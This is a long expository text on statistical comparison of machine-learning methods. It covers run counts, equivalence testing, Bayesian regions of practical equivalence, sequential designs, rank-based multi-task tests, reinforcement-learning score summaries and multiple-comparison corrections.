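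The Δ in the formula should be the smallest gap that would matter, not the gap seen in a pilot experiment. Colas and colleagues used the observed gap when planning their comparison of two kinds of exploratory noise. The gap in their five-run pilot was 1,382 points of reward, and they calculated that a one-sided test would miss a true gap of that size 51 per cent of the time with five runs and 19 per cent with ten. But the pilot's gap had a standard error of about 745, so another five-run pilot could have produced a gap half or twice as large, which would have multiplied or divided the number of runs required by about four.

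A researcher with a fixed budget can instead calculate the smallest gap that the available runs are likely to detect. Five runs of each method give 80 per cent power only if the gap is about two standard deviations or more. If the plausible gain is smaller, the experiment may well miss it.

### When more seeds do not help

The formula assumes that the variation comes from the training runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) tested that assumption on a task from XLand-MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. The agent sees only the cells in front of it and has 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained a network with memory and one without, using the same 30 seeds for both, and then replayed every trained network three more times on the same maps. The replays made it possible to separate variation due to seeds, maps and luck within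 an episode.

The network with memory succeeded in 84 per cent of test episodes and the other network in 59 per cent. On a fixed set of 64 test maps, a paired comparison would need 3 seeds to detect a true gap of 20 percentage points, 11 seeds for 10 points and 43 for 5 points. Each halving of the gap roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed, in line with the squared rule.

Those counts do not apply to a claim about new maps. Some maps are harder than others, and only adding maps reduces the variance this causes. For the network without memory, this variance was 0.091 per map. With 64 maps it contributes a standard error of √(0.091/64), or 3.8 percentage points, so the 95 per cent interval would extend more than 7 points either way however many training runs were made. An interval of ±5 points would need at least 140 maps. For the gap between the networks, an interval of ±5 points takes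 21 seeds on the fixed maps but 178 if the claim covers new ones. Generating more maps would take much less computation than the extra training runs.

Evaluating each trained agent several times can reduce the effect of luck within episodes. Some researchers count a training run as having "acquired" the task if the agent's success rate passed a threshold. Re-evaluating the same saved networks changed that result for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of runs that acquire the task would take 93 seeds with one evaluation per run and 46 with three.

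Running more seeds would not have exposed the flaw in the original comparison either. The reward for success falls over time, and only the network with memory could track time, by counting steps. When Reveron-Fonseca trained a memory-free network of the same size and gave it the time as an input, it succeeded in 91.7 per cent of episodes on new maps, compared with 95.0 per cent for the network with memory.

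### Why a nonsignificant result does not show equality

With only two runs of each method, a significance test rarely finds a difference, so the common practice of treating a nonsignificant result as proof of equality is especially misleading. A t-test on two runs each misses a true gap of one standard deviation about 90 per cent of the time, and a gap of three standard deviations about 61 per cent of the time. A nonsignificant result is therefore likely whether the methods are equal or far apart.

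This practice also rewards researchers for making as few runs as possible when they hope to show that a method performs as well as one that needs more computation.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes an *equivalence margin*, δ, below which a difference is too small to matter in practice. The null hypothesis is then that the methods differ by at least δ:

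H<sub>0</sub>: |Δ| ≥ δ, against H<sub>1</sub>: |Δ| < δ

Rejecting this hypothesis is positive evidence that the methods are practically equal. The standard procedure, *two one-sided tests* or TOST, comes from drug regulation, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it about as well as the original. One test asks whether the difference is above −δ and the other whether it is below δ:

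T<sub>−</sub> = (d + δ)/SE and T<sub>+</sub> = (d − δ)/SE

Here d is the observed difference and SE is its standard error, calculated as in Welch's test. The researcher concludes that the methods are equivalent only if T<sub>−</sub> is significantly above zero and T<sub>+</sub> is significantly below zero, each at the 5 per cent level. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

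Suppose A leads B by 0.2 points over 12 runs each, the standard deviation is 0.8 points and the equivalence margin is 1 point. The standard error is 0.8 × √(2/12), or 0.33, so T<sub>−</sub> is 3.67 and T<sub>+</sub> is −2.45. The larger p-value is 0.011, so the researcher can call the methods equivalent to within 1 point.

The two tests both succeed exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and δ. Here the interval runs from −0.36 to 0.76. The level is 90 rather than 95 per cent because each one-sided test allows a 5 per cent error in one tail. The overall false positive rate is still 5 per cent, because the true difference cannot be both below −δ and above δ. Krishnamachari recommends checking the stricter 95 per cent interval, which lowers the false positive rate to 2.5 per cent.

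If the new method uses less compute, the researcher may only need to show that it is not worse by more than δ. This *non-inferiority* claim requires just one of the two tests.

Knopov and Shvai applied the paired version of this test to the public collections of trained models described earlier. The table shows some of their results, converted to percentage points of accuracy.

| Comparison | Pairs of runs | Difference | 90% interval | Equal within 1 point? | Equal within 2 points? |
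|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two optimisers | 10 | −0.02 | −0.80 to 0.77 | Yes | Yes |
| MNLI, two learning rates | 25 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.52 | Yes | Yes |
| SST-2, two learning rates | 25 | 0.84 | 0.67 to 1.01 | Undecided | Yes |
| RTE, two learning rates | 25 | 9.83 | 7.37 to 12.29 | No | No |
| RTE, shorter or longer pretraining | 5 | 4.04 | −1.34 to 9.43 | Undecided | Undecided |

On MNLI, one learning rate is almost certainly better than the other, but the difference is small enough that the two are equivalent within a point. In the last row, the difference between the two kinds of pretraining is not significant, but it could be more than 9 points. A paper that relied on the significance test alone would have called them "on par".

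### How many runs an equivalence claim needs

If the methods are truly equal, the test succeeds when the observed difference falls within δ − z<sub>1−α</sub>SE of zero. The probability of this is 2Φ(δ/SE − z<sub>1−α</sub>) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting it equal to the desired power π and solving for n gives the formula of Knopov and Shvai:

n ≥ 2(σ² + v)(z<sub>1−α</sub> + z<sub>(1+π)/2</sub>)²/δ²

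Here σ² is the seed-level variance and v is the item-level variance. For a claim about one shared test set, the observed variance between runs again replaces the whole sum. Adding v would needlessly raise the number of runs required on SST-2 from 5 to 20.

For 80 per cent power, the formula gives 17.1 times the variance divided by δ². Showing that two methods are equal within a point therefore takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference of a point. As with detecting a difference, halving δ quadruples the number of runs.

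Their main case study began with a failed equivalence claim. Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model to recognise unfamiliar images, with two runs of each. The score was AUROC, averaged over five test sets, and the equivalence margin was 0.01. The averages were 0.702 and 0.708. The difference of 0.006 was within the margin, but the equivalence test gave p = 0.33.

With only two runs, the test was almost certain not to show that the methods perform equally well. The standard error was 0.008, and with so few runs the 90 per cent interval extends about 2.9 standard errors, or 0.023, each side of the measured difference. Even if the averages had been identical, the interval would have been more than twice as wide as the margin allows. The test could succeed only if the runs lay unusually close together. In a simulation with the same variance and no true difference, it succeeded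 in about 3 per cent of experiments.

With a small correction for estimating the variance, the formula gives the following run counts for 80 per cent power.

| Margin (AUROC) | 0.005 | 0.0075 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per method | 45 | 21 | 12 | 6 | at least 5 |

The authors set a minimum of five runs because the formula is unreliable for smaller counts. They warn that all these figures assume the methods are exactly equal. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, 12 runs would show equivalence only 36 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent power would require about 42 runs.

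Two methods can be equivalent on average and still differ on individual test sets. The new training method led by 0.028 on one of the five test sets and trailed by 0.012 on another, and both differences were outside the margin. A user who cares about a particular kind of image would need a separate test on that kind of image.

### Pilots that are too small

The formulas require a value for the variance. A pilot experiment is the obvious way to get one, but a small pilot estimates the variance badly. In the case study, the variance came from two runs per method, and its 95 per cent interval was so wide that the required number of runs could have been anything from 4 to several hundred. The figure of 12 is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

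Knopov and Shvai tested the whole procedure on their collection of 1,000 CIFAR-10 networks. They treated draws from the collection as runs of two imaginary methods, whose true difference was zero because all the networks came from one algorithm. They drew five pilot runs for each method, used the variance to calculate how many runs would give 80 per cent power, and then drew that many fresh runs for the equivalence test. Two-thirds of the pilots gave too small a count. The test showed equivalence 66 per cent of the time with a margin for which the full collection implied 12 runs, and 60 per cent of the time with a tighter margin that needed 33.

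One reason is that a variance estimated from a few runs is more often too low than too high. The other is that this collection has a long tail of bad runs, which ten pilot runs often miss.

Their remedy is to plan with an upper confidence bound for the variance instead of the estimate. With five pilot runs per method, the 80 per cent upper bound is 1.74 times the estimated variance. This raised the success rates to 80 and 78 per cent but took about one and a half times as much computation in total. Because of the bad runs, the bound covered the true variance in only 61 per cent of pilots, rather than the nominal 80 per cent.

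Colas and colleagues had found the same problem when planning tests for a difference. A five-run pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40 per cent, which would lead a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend pilots of at least 20 runs. That is often most of the experiment, so the upper bound is more practical when each run takes a lot of compute. In either case, it is simplest to leave the pilot runs out of the final test.

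### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis assigns a probability distribution to the true difference. It starts with a *prior*, which expresses what the researcher thought before the experiment, and combines it with the data to give a *posterior*. In the simplest case, with n paired differences and a prior that favours no particular value, Williams gives the posterior as a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the mean difference, with scale s/√n.

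The researcher then sets a *region of practical equivalence*, or ROPE, around zero. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) uses the range from −1 to 1 percentage point of accuracy. The posterior gives the probability that A is better by more than this margin, that B is better by more than this margin, and that the two are practically equal. The researcher accepts one of these conclusions if its probability reaches a threshold such as 0.95, and otherwise leaves the question open.

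Suppose ten pairs of runs have a mean difference of 0.4 points and a standard deviation of 0.8. The posterior is centred at 0.4 with a scale of 0.25. With a region of ±1 point, the probability of practical equality is 98 per cent, so the researcher concludes that the methods are practically equal. With ±0.5 points, it is 65 per cent, with most of the rest in A's favour, and the researcher can't draw a conclusion. A t-test on the same data gives p = 0.15, which shows neither that the methods differ nor that they are equal.

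One of Williams's examples shows that the two approaches can lead to different conclusions. A graph neural network and a large language model were given pairs of sentences mixing Danish and English, and had to choose the natural sentence in each pair. On 198 pairs only the graph network was right, and on 159 only the language model was. McNemar's test gives p = 0.045, a significant difference in favour of the graph network. The Bayesian version is inconclusive, giving a 57 per cent probability that the graph network is better by a practical amount and a 43 per cent probability that the two are equal for practical purposes.

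When a score has no natural unit, Williams sets the equivalence region to ±0.1 standard deviations of the differences. This default is poorly suited to comparing training runs because the posterior's width is also proportional to that standard deviation. Even if the observed difference is exactly zero, the researcher needs about 385 pairs to reach a 95 per cent probability of equivalence. Williams compares two classifiers with this default on 176 independent cases and cannot decide whether they are equivalent. With so few cases, the probability of equivalence could not have exceeded about 81 per cent, whatever the data.

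### The dispute over significance tests

Benavoli and colleagues want machine learning to abandon significance tests, and Williams also recommends Bayesian methods. They mainly object that researchers want to know how probable it is that A beats B, and a p-value does not give this probability. They add that two different algorithms almost never have exactly equal accuracy, so a researcher with enough data can nearly always reject the null hypothesis and learns little by doing so.

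They illustrate this with two simple classifiers on 54 data sets. On a data set about hepatitis, a test on 15 cross-validation results gave p = 0.077, and a test on all 100 gave p = 0.048. The difference became "significant" although the two classifiers were less than a point apart in nearly all of the results. The example is slightly unfair because the extra results came from reshuffling the same patients, but the same thing happens with new data.

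Very different results can also have similar p-values. On two other data sets, p was about 0.001, but the differences ranged from −25 to 10 points on one and from −7 to 0 on the other.

The frequentist reply is that TOST controls the error rate, which matters to someone who reads hundreds of claims of equality and wants to know how many will be wrong. For any true difference at or beyond the margin, TOST limits false claims to about 5 per cent, without a prior. In Knopov and Shvai's simulations with the true difference exactly at the margin, the rate stayed close to 5 per cent, even when the scores were skewed or long-tailed. As they point out, a region of practical equivalence leads to a decision based on posterior probability, not on a test with a controlled false positive rate. A posterior probability of 95 per cent does not generally limit false claims to 5 per cent, because it depends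 on the prior.

Much of the Bayesian criticism also targets the practice of testing for a difference of exactly zero and reporting only the p-value. An equivalence test does not assume exact equality, and an interval shows both the size of the difference and its uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues object that the 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, but a posterior probability threshold of 0.95 is also arbitrary.

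For a single comparison with a prior that favours no value, the Bayesian rule and TOST hardly differ. The Bayesian rule accepts equality when the two tails of the posterior outside the region add up to at most 5 per cent, while TOST requires only that each tail be at most 5 per cent. Any pair of methods that passes the Bayesian rule therefore also passes TOST, so TOST's limit on false claims of equality also applies to the Bayesian rule. The choice between them matters mainly with informative priors or models that share information across tasks. In an ordinary comparison, the margin and the number of runs matter far more.

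### Who should set the margin, and when

Researchers have to choose the margin, because it cannot be calculated. *Time for a Change* and *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) both use one percentage point, though the second paper acknowledges that no limits are uniquely correct. Williams notes that the significance of one point depends on the starting accuracy. Raising accuracy from 95 to 96 per cent removes one in five errors, while raising it from 75 to 76 per cent removes one in 25.

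Knopov and Shvai define the margin as the smallest difference that would change a practical decision. In their case study, the new training method was harder to implement and tune, and they judged that a gain of less than 0.01 would not justify the extra work. Krishnamachari similarly suggests basing the margin on something outside the experiment, such as a service guarantee or an energy budget.

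The equivalence margin should depend on how large a difference matters to users, not on how many runs the budget allows. On RTE, showing equivalence within 1 point would take 636 runs per method, while 5 points would take 27. But if a 3-point loss matters to users, passing a test with a 5-point margin doesn't rule out a loss that size. If a narrower margin would take more runs than the budget allows, the paper should conclude that the benchmark is too noisy to show equivalence at a useful margin.

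The researcher should fix the margin before seeing any results. On SST-2, the interval ended at 1.01 points, so the two methods count as equivalent with a margin of 1.1 points but not with a margin of 1. A researcher who had already seen the interval could easily justify the larger margin. Knopov and Shvai acknowledge that they set the margin in their own case study during the analysis, so they present the study as an illustration.

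Before the second set of runs, Reveron-Fonseca specified in the plan that an advantage for memory would count only if it was at least 15 points. The advantage over the memory-free network with a clock was 3.3 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.0. This was statistically significant, so without the threshold a paper could have presented it as confirmation that memory helps.

People proposing a method benefit from a wide margin when they claim equality and a narrow one when they claim improvement. It would be better for a benchmark's users to agree on a margin, but few have done so. Until then, researchers can apply the same margin throughout a paper. If they present a half-point gain as progress, they shouldn't dismiss a half-point loss as equality. Reporting the 90 per cent interval also lets readers apply their own margin.

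### Adding runs until the result is significant

Adding runs until a test gives a significant result raises the false positive rate, because each extra test is another chance to get a false positive. For example, a researcher might make five runs of each method, find p = 0.09, then make five more and test again. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level after every five runs, stopping at the first significant result or after 25 runs, will find a difference between identical methods about 14 per cent of the time. With ten tests the rate is about 19 per cent, and with unlimited runs it approaches 100 per cent. Stopping as soon as an equivalence test succeeds also inflates that test's error rate.

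Researchers can create the same danger without extra runs by choosing the metric or the subset of results after seeing the data. Krishnamachari warns that this amounts to running many unreported tests, and advises researchers to commit to these choices beforehand.

Looking at the data early is legitimate if the plan allows for it. In a *group sequential design*, the researcher decides in advance when to test and uses a stricter threshold each time. With five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5 per cent. The maximum number of runs must be about a fifth larger than in a fixed-size experiment with the same power, but the experiment can stop early when the difference is large. Another common choice makes the early thresholds very strict and leaves the last one near 0.04. This design needs almost no extra runs but rarely stops at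 the first test.

These thresholds assume a fixed schedule of tests. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes more flexible methods. *Alpha spending*, which dates from 1983, divides the permitted 5 per cent chance of a false positive among the successive tests. *Always-valid* p-values remain correct however often the researcher checks the results. Other methods predict the final outcome from the data so far, so that the researcher can abandon an experiment that is unlikely to show an effect.

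*AdaStop* (2023) applies group sequential testing to comparisons of reinforcement-learning agents. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) introduces STEP, a test for comparing two robot controllers by whether each trial succeeds. In simulations, STEP and two older sequential tests kept the false-positive rate within the allowed limit, but repeating an ordinary test as trials accumulated did not. STEP came closest to the limit, while the older tests were stricter than necessary. Because the controllers are already trained, this kind of experiment compares trained models, not the algorithms that produced them.

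Sequential designs save the most when runs take a lot of computation and the researcher makes them in batches. If a laboratory launches all its runs at once on separate machines, a sequential design saves nothing, because every run has already started when the first results arrive.

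## Comparisons over many tasks or many methods

When a researcher claims that method A is better than method B at classifying medical records or playing video games, the claim also covers tasks that nobody has tried. More runs on the tasks already tried cannot settle the claim, because A's advantage differs from task to task.

Suppose A's true advantage over B has variance τ² between tasks. The researcher picks M tasks at random and makes n pairs of runs on each, and the difference within a pair varies around that task's true advantage with variance s². The average difference then has

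variance = τ²/M + s²/(Mn).

More runs per task shrink only the second term. The table gives standard errors for τ = 3 points and s = 1 point.

| Tasks | Pairs of runs per task | Standard error, claim about tasks of this kind | Standard error, claim about these tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 100 | 1.34 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.10 |

For the general claim, twenty times as many runs make almost no difference, while four times as many tasks halve the error.

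Treating tasks as the sample also avoids the problem of overlapping cross-validation folds. Demšar points out that a comparison across data sets uses the folds only to get one reliable score per method on each data set, and takes the variance from the differences between data sets. The data sets must be independent, so five versions of the same one add little.

### Demšar's procedure

To compare two methods over many data sets, Demšar recommends applying the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the difference in score on each data set. A paired t-test assumes that a point of accuracy means the same on an easy task as on a hard one, and a single extreme data set can dominate the result. The Wilcoxon test also gives larger differences more weight, but only according to their rank.

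Demšar also advises against counting only the data sets on which a win is statistically significant. If algorithm A beat algorithm B on all of 1,000 independent data sets, luck could hardly explain the results, even if no single win was significant.

For three or more methods, the procedure starts with the *Friedman test*. The researcher ranks the k methods on each of the M tasks, giving 1 to the best and averaging the ranks of ties. If all methods were equivalent, their average ranks R<sub>j</sub> should be close to each other, and the test measures how far apart they are:

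χ²<sub>F</sub> = (12M / (k(k+1))) × (ΣR<sub>j</sub>² − k(k+1)²/4)

Here are invented accuracies for three methods on five tasks, with ranks in brackets.

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 (1) | 89 (2) | 84 (3) |
| 2 | 78 (1) | 75 (2) | 70 (3) |
| 3 | 85 (2) | 86 (1) | 80 (3) |
| 4 | 66 (1) | 64 (3) | 65 (2) |
| 5 | 95 (1) | 93 (2) | 90 (3) |
| Average rank | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The squared average ranks sum to 13.28, so χ²<sub>F</sub> = 5 × (13.28 − 12) = 6.4. With so few tasks, the researcher should use exact tables instead of the chi-squared approximation, and these give p = 0.039. The methods are therefore not all equivalent, but the test does not identify which ones differ.

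The *Nemenyi test* then compares each pair. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

CD = q√(k(k+1)/(6M)),

where q depends on the number of methods and is 2.343 for three methods at the 5 per cent level. Here CD = 2.343 × √0.4 = 1.48. A and C are 1.6 ranks apart, so they differ significantly, while the gaps of 0.8 between A and B and between B and C are too small. Researchers usually draw this as a *critical difference diagram*, which places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those that do not differ significantly. Sometimes the Friedman test rejects and the Nemenyi test finds no differing pair. The data then support only the conclusion that some of the methods differ.

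Wilcoxon tests on the same pairs find no significant differences. A beats C on all five tasks, but the smallest possible two-sided p-value with five tasks is 0.0625. (Demšar's table for the simpler sign test lists five wins out of five as significant, which the exact calculation does not support.) If a researcher compares all three pairs and corrects for multiple comparisons, no pair can reach significance with fewer than seven tasks.

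### How a third method changes the verdict on two others

Average ranks depend on every method in the comparison, so adding a method C can change the Nemenyi test's result for A and B. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, describe a case that can easily arise in practice. A researcher compares a new method A with an existing method B and includes weaker variants of A. On tasks where B wins, A comes second, just ahead of its variants. On tasks where A wins, its variants also beat B, which comes last.

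Suppose the new method and B each win on 10 of 20 tasks, so they tie when compared alone. Suppose the table also includes three weaker variants of the new method, which rank below it on every task but above B whenever B loses. The new method's average rank is then (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5, and B's is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of 1.36, so the new method is significantly better according to the test.

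Adding methods to a comparison can also hide a real difference. In a simulation by Benavoli and colleagues with 20 data sets, a sign test on two methods detected the difference between them 94 per cent of the time. With three much better methods added, the average-rank test detected it less than 5 per cent of the time. The two methods' ranks were as far apart as before, but the critical difference grows with the number of methods.

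Benavoli and colleagues recommend following the Friedman test with Wilcoxon or sign tests, which use only the results of the two methods being compared. But they still correct for the number of comparisons, so the other methods included can still affect whether the difference between those two counts as significant. Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, showed this with published results for 23 time-series classifiers on 108 data sets. They fixed four classifiers, added every possible set of four others, and applied Wilcoxon tests with a standard correction. The 3,876 combinations produced four different patterns of significant differences among the original four.

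Their alternative, the *Multi-Comparison Matrix*, has a cell for each pair of methods, containing the mean difference in score, the number of wins, ties and losses, and an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value. Adding or removing other methods doesn't change what is in the cell. The matrix orders methods by mean score, so one task with a huge difference can decide the order, which is the problem ranks were meant to solve. Readers can spot this by checking the win counts next to the mean.

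### Summaries in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually test on a fixed suite of games or simulated robots, with only a few training runs per task. For Atari video games, they rescale each score so that random play gets 0 and a typical human gets 1. An agent can score 50 on one game and 0.1 on another, so a handful of games may dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but an agent could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering it.

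Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from those runs. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs per game and compared medians. Medians from so few runs varied enough to reverse some published rankings, and reliable comparisons would have required 50 to 100 runs per game.

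"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all games and runs, discards the top and bottom quarters, and averages the rest. Suppose an agent has two runs on each of four games and scores 0.1 and 0.2 on the first game, 0.4 and 0.6 on the second, 1.1 and 1.3 on the third, and 8 and 10 on the fourth. The mean is 2.71, mostly because of the last game. The interquartile mean is (0.4 + 0.6 + 1.1 + 1.3)/4 = 0.85. The interquartile mean varies much less from sample to sample than the median and can detect an improvement with far fewer runs.

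In this example, however, trimming removes every score from two games. If the scores on the last game fell from 8 and 10 to 1.4 and 1.5, the interquartile mean would still be 0.85. It would also stay the same if the scores on the hardest game rose from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in both runs. Trimming may also remove different games for different algorithms, so two interquartile means can be based on different sets of games.

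A *performance profile* shows the full distribution of scores by plotting, for every threshold x, the fraction of runs that score above x, with each game weighted equally. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, that algorithm stochastically dominates the other. The curves often cross. For example, among algorithms trained for longer on Atari, IQN did better than Rainbow at thresholds above 2 and worse below. The profile doesn't show which scores came from which games, so two algorithms that excel on opposite halves of the suite can have identical curves.

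Agarwal and colleagues also report the *probability of improvement*, which is P(A>B) averaged over tasks. On Procgen, a suite of 16 games, several published improvements had a probability of improvement of only 50 to 70 per cent. Like P(A>B) on a single task, this measure does not account for the size of a win.

They estimate uncertainty with a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each game. Pooling the games makes this much more dependable than a bootstrap on one task. The intervals had about the right coverage with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. Every resample contains the same games, however, so the interval corresponds to the last column of the first table above. It can show that A is better on these 26 games, but it doesn't account for the uncertainty about whether A would be better on another game.

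Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) argue in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers should rarely rank algorithms at all, because a benchmark suite is a small and biased sample of the problems people might use an algorithm on. Even on Atari, shortening the training changes the ranking dramatically. They prefer experiments that explain why an algorithm fails, such as small environments built to isolate one difficulty, because explanations are more likely to carry over to new problems. They also warn against averaging over three or five runs and against dropping outliers without good reason. The warning about outliers concerns runs that researchers leave out, but it is also a reason to report failures separately when the main summary trims them.

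Suite-wide summaries still have some use despite this objection. For a team choosing an algorithm for a new problem, performance on 26 games is better evidence than performance on one. But a narrow interval around an interquartile mean does not resolve the objection.

Use of the interquartile mean has since spread. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it with stratified bootstrap intervals to test agents on modified Atari games. It first averages the variants of each game, so that games with many variants do not count more than others. *PEARL* (2026) uses it to check a comparison based on ordinary means, and the ranking of its seven methods stays the same. In *SUN* (2026), a study of how agents explore, a weak but stable method ranks higher by the median than by the interquartile mean. That paper also reports the score for every environment,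 and a baseline came first in 4 of the 26 combinations of environment and metric.

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) adapt the approach to agents that operate phone apps. Their bootstrap resamples both the kinds of task within each app and the attempts, because an agent's successes on related tasks are correlated. They selected the apps by hand and do not resample them, so their intervals do not extend to new apps.

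*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) earlier proposed rescaling each algorithm's scores by how its runs compare with those of the other algorithms. Its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in this rescaling, which most other intervals leave out. But the rescaled scores again depend on which other algorithms are in the study.

### Models that keep the sources of variation apart

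A *mixed-effects model* estimates several sources of variation together, treating the methods as a fixed factor and the other sources as random. For method i on task j, with hyperparameter search s and run r, the score is

y<sub>ijsr</sub> = μ + α<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>j</sub> + c<sub>ij</sub> + h<sub>ijs</sub> + e<sub>ijsr</sub>

where α<sub>i</sub> is the method's overall effect and b<sub>j</sub> the difficulty of the task. The term c<sub>ij</sub> measures how well this method suits this task, h<sub>ijs</sub> is luck in the search, and e<sub>ijsr</sub> is variation between runs. In a comparison of two methods, b<sub>j</sub> cancels out, but c<sub>ij</sub> does not. It is the source of τ².

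In the worked table, A's lead over B on the five tasks is 2, 3, −1, 2 and 2 points, with a mean of 1.6 and a variance of 2.3. Suppose each lead is an average over five pairs of runs, and the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 1 point. Run noise then contributes 1²/5 = 0.2 to the variance, leaving 2.1 for real differences between tasks. The 95 per cent interval for A's average lead on these five tasks is about 1.2 to 2.0 points. For tasks of this kind in general, the interval widens to −0.3 to 3.5 points, because the sample is then five tasks rather than 25 pairs of runs.

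If the researcher tuned each method only once per task, the 2.1 also includes luck in those searches, and no model can separate the two. Separating them requires repeated searches on at least some tasks. With H searches per method and task, and n runs after each search, the variance of the average lead is

τ²/M + 2σ<sub>h</sub>²/(MH) + 2σ<sub>r</sub>²/(MHn),

where σ<sub>h</sub>² and σ<sub>r</sub>² are the variances due to searches and runs. Take τ = 1.5 points, σ<sub>h</sub> and σ<sub>r</sub> = 1 point, and five runs per search. Five tasks with one search each give a standard error of 0.96 points. Tripling the number of searches lowers it to 0.78. Using the same computation for 15 tasks with one search each lowers it to 0.56. Extra tasks reduce all three terms, so repeated searches are mainly useful for finding out how much tuning luck matters.

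Unlike the older tests, such models can also estimate the correlation between repeated runs on the same benchmark problem. Carrasco, García and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests*, surveyed the methods proposed for comparing optimisation algorithms and found no specific test that does this.

A *Bayesian hierarchical model* has the same layers and adds a prior for the unknown quantities. In the version Williams describes, each task has its own true difference Δ<sub>j</sub>, and these differences come from a common distribution centred on Δ<sub>0</sub>, the average difference over all such tasks. The model therefore pulls noisy results towards the average. If noise and real differences between tasks contribute equally to the variance, the estimate for each task lies halfway between its own result and the overall mean.

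The model can also predict the result on the next task. In the worked example, if true leads followed a normal distribution with mean 1.6 and variance 2.1, B would be better on about 13 per cent of new tasks. Someone with a particular task in mind may find this more useful than the average lead.

These models require scores that mean the same thing on every task. When they do not, Williams suggests estimating how often A beats B on a task drawn at random, which needs no common scale. The models are also weaker when there are few tasks. With five leads, the 95 per cent interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.9 to 4.4 points, so the conclusion of a Bayesian analysis can depend heavily on the prior for τ. A table of all the results is probably more informative than either kind of model when there are only five tasks.

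### Correcting for many comparisons

Each additional comparison between methods is another chance of a false positive. If a researcher tests 20 independent null hypotheses at the 5 per cent level and all are true, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. Comparing every pair of seven methods takes 21 tests.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 tests must have p < 0.0025. The chance of any false positive is then at most 20 × 0.0025 = 5 per cent, even if the tests are related.

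*Holm's procedure* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and rejects at least as many hypotheses, so the only good reason to prefer Bonferroni is simplicity. With m tests, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m−1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues give p-values for all ten pairs of five time-series classifiers. The table shows the four pairs that include MultiROCKET, the most accurate of the five, with Holm's thresholds for two families of tests.

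| MultiROCKET compared with | p | Threshold among all ten pairs | Threshold among these four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ≤ 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.0125 |
| InceptionTime | 0.0008 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| ROCKET | 0.0023 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| H-InceptionTime | 0.0149 | 0.0125 | 0.05 |

When all ten pairs are tested, the last difference is not significant. If the researcher had planned only to compare MultiROCKET with the other four, all four differences would be significant under Holm's procedure, but only three under Bonferroni, which uses a threshold of 0.0125 for every comparison. Demšar therefore advises against testing every pair when the only question is whether a new method beats the existing ones. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) describes more powerful procedures for studies that need to test every pair. These use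 the logical links between hypotheses. For example, if A and B differ, C cannot be equal to both.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues would drop any correction for multiple comparisons. With a correction, the same evidence about two methods can be significant in a study that compares few methods and not in one that compares many, so someone who wants to report that a new method is "not significantly worse" than the best can add more methods. They also note that a proper correction would have to count every variant the researcher tried and discarded, which is seldom feasible.

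The Bayesian argument against corrections starts from the belief that a difference is rarely exactly zero. Williams quotes Gelman and colleagues, who wrote in 2012 that they seldom worry about false positives for this reason. A hierarchical model that treats 20 methods as draws from a common distribution also deals with part of the problem directly, because it pulls extreme results towards the average and so reduces the apparent lead of a lucky method.

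The model gives this protection only if it includes all the comparisons together. Williams recommends the simpler approach of analysing each method separately against a reference, and leaves a hierarchical model of the methods for future work. With a prior that favours no value, a separate analysis puts more than 97.5 per cent of the probability on one side of zero exactly when a t-test gives p < 0.05. Twenty such analyses would therefore mislead as often as 20 uncorrected tests. A region of practical equivalence helps by excluding trivial differences, but with few runs, chance can also produce large differences. A hierarchical model also cannot account for variants that the researcher tried but left out of the data.

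A sensible compromise is to name the main comparisons before the experiment, usually the new method against two or three strong competitors, and apply Holm's procedure to those. The paper can report uncorrected intervals for all other pairs and label them exploratory. Patterson and colleagues advise researchers to compare fewer algorithms, because correcting for many comparisons requires many more runs.

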